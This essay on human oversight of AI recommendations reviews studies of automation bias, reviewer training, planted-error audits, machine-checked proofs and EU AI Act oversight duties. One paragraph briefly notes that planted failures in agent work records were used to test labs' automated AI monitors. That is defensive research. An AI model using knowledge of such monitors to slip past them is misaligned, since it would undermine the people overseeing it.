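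People who understand a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers built faults into the player's AI. One version stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner, though the players who worked out the fault may also have been better at the game. The paper suggests that a simple, consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable but less predictable one.

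Many people do not work out such patterns by themselves. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, only half of the participants correctly described the kinds of case on which an AI did especially badly or well, and that half performed better. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues therefore automated the search for patterns in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software finds groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. Participants learned the resulting rules before they started work.

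This training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in unclear road images. It made no difference when they answered multiple-choice exam questions. Showing people advice on when to use the AI, without any training, made their answers to the exam questions worse. Results may differ between the two tasks because someone who knows to ignore the AI can look at the road image again, but may not know the answer to an exam question.

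*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) supports this explanation. In its three experiments, people read descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could improve decisions, but their effect depended on how obvious the AI's failures were and whether people could correct them. A reviewer will probably notice an absurd error without a description, so descriptions should help most with plausible errors that the reviewer can correct once alerted.

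What reviewers have learned can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users expect of a system. In the example above, a reviewer who checks the 20 cases with abbreviations misses two errors in 100 cases. If an update cuts the system's errors from ten to six, but only one of the six is in a case with abbreviations, a reviewer who keeps checking the same 20 cases misses five. The final decisions are then less accurate than before, even though the system is more accurate.

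### Disclosure, records and display

In the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues, all the second readers saw a page about the AI's accuracy and common failures before they started, so the study can't show whether that page helped. The researchers did test another measure by telling the second reader, for a random half of the cases, whether a radiologist or the AI had given the first opinion.

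Second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of cases (about 84 of 440) when they knew the source and 13.6% (about 60 of 440) when they didn't. These percentages are of all cases, including those the first reader got right. The odds of a correct final decision were also about 1.4 times as high when second readers knew the source, so they weren't just rejecting more opinions regardless of whether they were correct.

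It is less clear why disclosure helped. The study's summary attributes the extra corrections to readers knowing that the first opinion came from AI, but the detailed results compare readers who knew the source, whether or not it was AI, with readers who didn't. Readers may have become warier of the AI, or they may have used the source to decide which mistakes to look for.

Keeping a record of the AI's advice may have the opposite effect. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had made them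 up and 12 were wrong. The researchers told the radiologists before two of these sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before the other that they would not. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on each image with an "abnormal" AI result.

The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story. The table shows how often the other five were wrong about the 12 X-rays with false results.

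| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed | Unnecessary scans recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result that would stay on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result that would not stay on file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result that would stay on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists recommended significantly fewer unnecessary scans when they thought nobody would keep the AI's result, and missed significantly fewer cancers when the AI used boxes. The other two improvements could be due to chance. Even the significant improvements amount to only two or three readings each, because the five radiologists made 20 judgements about the missed cancers and 40 about the false alarms. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the images three times.

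Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI if the disagreement goes on record, because agreeing seems safer if someone later sues. The AI had labeled the images with missed cancers as normal, so its boxes could not have pointed to those cancers. The researchers think the boxes may have saved radiologists effort on other images, leaving more attention for the ones with missed cancers.

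Hospitals need to keep AI results so that they can investigate mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and that institutions audit a sample of the agreements. Agreeing would then no longer be easier than disagreeing, but reviewers would have to write something about every case.

### Judging first

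The same work recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should stop the advice from shaping what they notice, but it did little in the Milan mammography experiment. The AI's altered ratings misled radiologists there about a third of the time, whether or not they recorded their own judgement first.

Judging first can also make people defend their initial answer, even against correct advice. It takes longer too, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before looking at the advice, which removes much of the reason for having a machine.

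The better argument for judging first is that agreement is then evidence that the answer is right. In the earlier example of a doctor and a machine whose errors were unrelated, about 90% of their shared answers were right. If that doctor had gone along with the machine, they would have agreed on everything, and only 80% of their shared answers would have been right. First judgements also show which cases the doctor and the machine disagree about. Hospital staff can follow these up to find out who is usually right, even if they collect first judgements for only a small sample of cases.

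### Planted errors

An institution can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a precedent from medical testing, in which samples with known but undisclosed results are tested alongside patients' samples. It also describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test the automated monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use. According to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

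A useful test needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches about half of 25, the true catch rate could be from about 30% to 70%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. If a reviewer handles 50 cases a day and one of them is planted, the test would take up 2% of the working day, and the reviewer would need 100 days to see 100 planted errors.

The test also has to include recommendations that the institution has confirmed are correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch tenfold overdoses may still miss a normal dose that is wrong for the patient. In medicine, somebody also has to make sure that planted errors never reach a real patient, for example by using invented patients.

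Planting errors can change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If one real recommendation in 50 is wrong, adding one planted error for every 50 cases roughly doubles how often reviewers see errors. People are better at spotting things that occur more often, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate before the test. That is a problem for a one-off test, but it could be an advantage if the institution keeps planting errors.

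### Looking at many cases

Some errors that look reasonable one at a time become obvious in the totals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Suppose a clinic prescribes antibiotics for 30% of coughs before it installs an AI adviser and 50% afterward. Each prescription may look fine to the doctor who approves it, but the increase is a good reason to investigate.

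Totals don't always settle whether something is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so it fails the test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's rule. With groups this small, inviting one more woman would also have made the rates equal.

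### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check an answer without anyone judging whether it looks right. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read closely, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

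The proof checker rejects a persuasive but invalid step just as it would reject nonsense. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant to prove, and that the proof doesn't rely on any extra assumptions. An error in a definition could still look plausible, but reviewers have far less to read than if they had to check the proof.

A proof can be certified without anyone understanding it. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Unlike Lean, the video tests the author rather than the proof, so a fluent speaker could still explain a false result convincingly.

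Medical advice can rarely be checked this way because nobody can write down everything that would make it right. A program can confirm that a dose is within the usual range, but not that the patient described the pain accurately or that a treatment will work for them. Legal decisions are even harder to check. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, nothing outside the legal process can establish that a judicial decision is correct, and the outcome of one legal procedure can be assessed only through another.

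Software can check some parts of the advice, for example by looking up whether a cited case exists or comparing a prescription with the allergies in the patient's record. These checks are most useful for errors that look plausible but are easy to catch with a lookup, such as an invented citation. They can't establish whether a real case supports the argument, so a lawyer still has to read the case.

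### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

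These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, law enforcement and the administration of justice. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In general, systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

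The law expects more of overseers than they have managed in experiments. For example, the nurses and physicians who judged written cases accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations even though they got feedback. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since the participants Vicente and Matute warned still made more errors than people without AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to tell overseers about the bias, and argues that the law should demand measures that reduce it.

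Overseers may also lack the time or authority to use what they know. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, job centres used an algorithm to decide how much support each unemployed person would get. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

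Providers control a system's design, but deployers control the workload, training and working conditions that also affect automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions about both, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking of applicants by hand. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need.

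*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists with tests as ways to show that oversight meets legal requirements. A checklist might confirm that overseers have had training and that the system has a stop button. A test would measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time. A reviewer who misses half the errors could pass the checklist but not a well-designed test.

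Without such tests, it would be hard to prove after an accident that automation bias caused it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that a single wrong decision rarely shows bias, because a careful reviewer might have made the same mistake. Courts would probably rely on experts, who could look at how quickly the reviewer had approved the system's recommendations.
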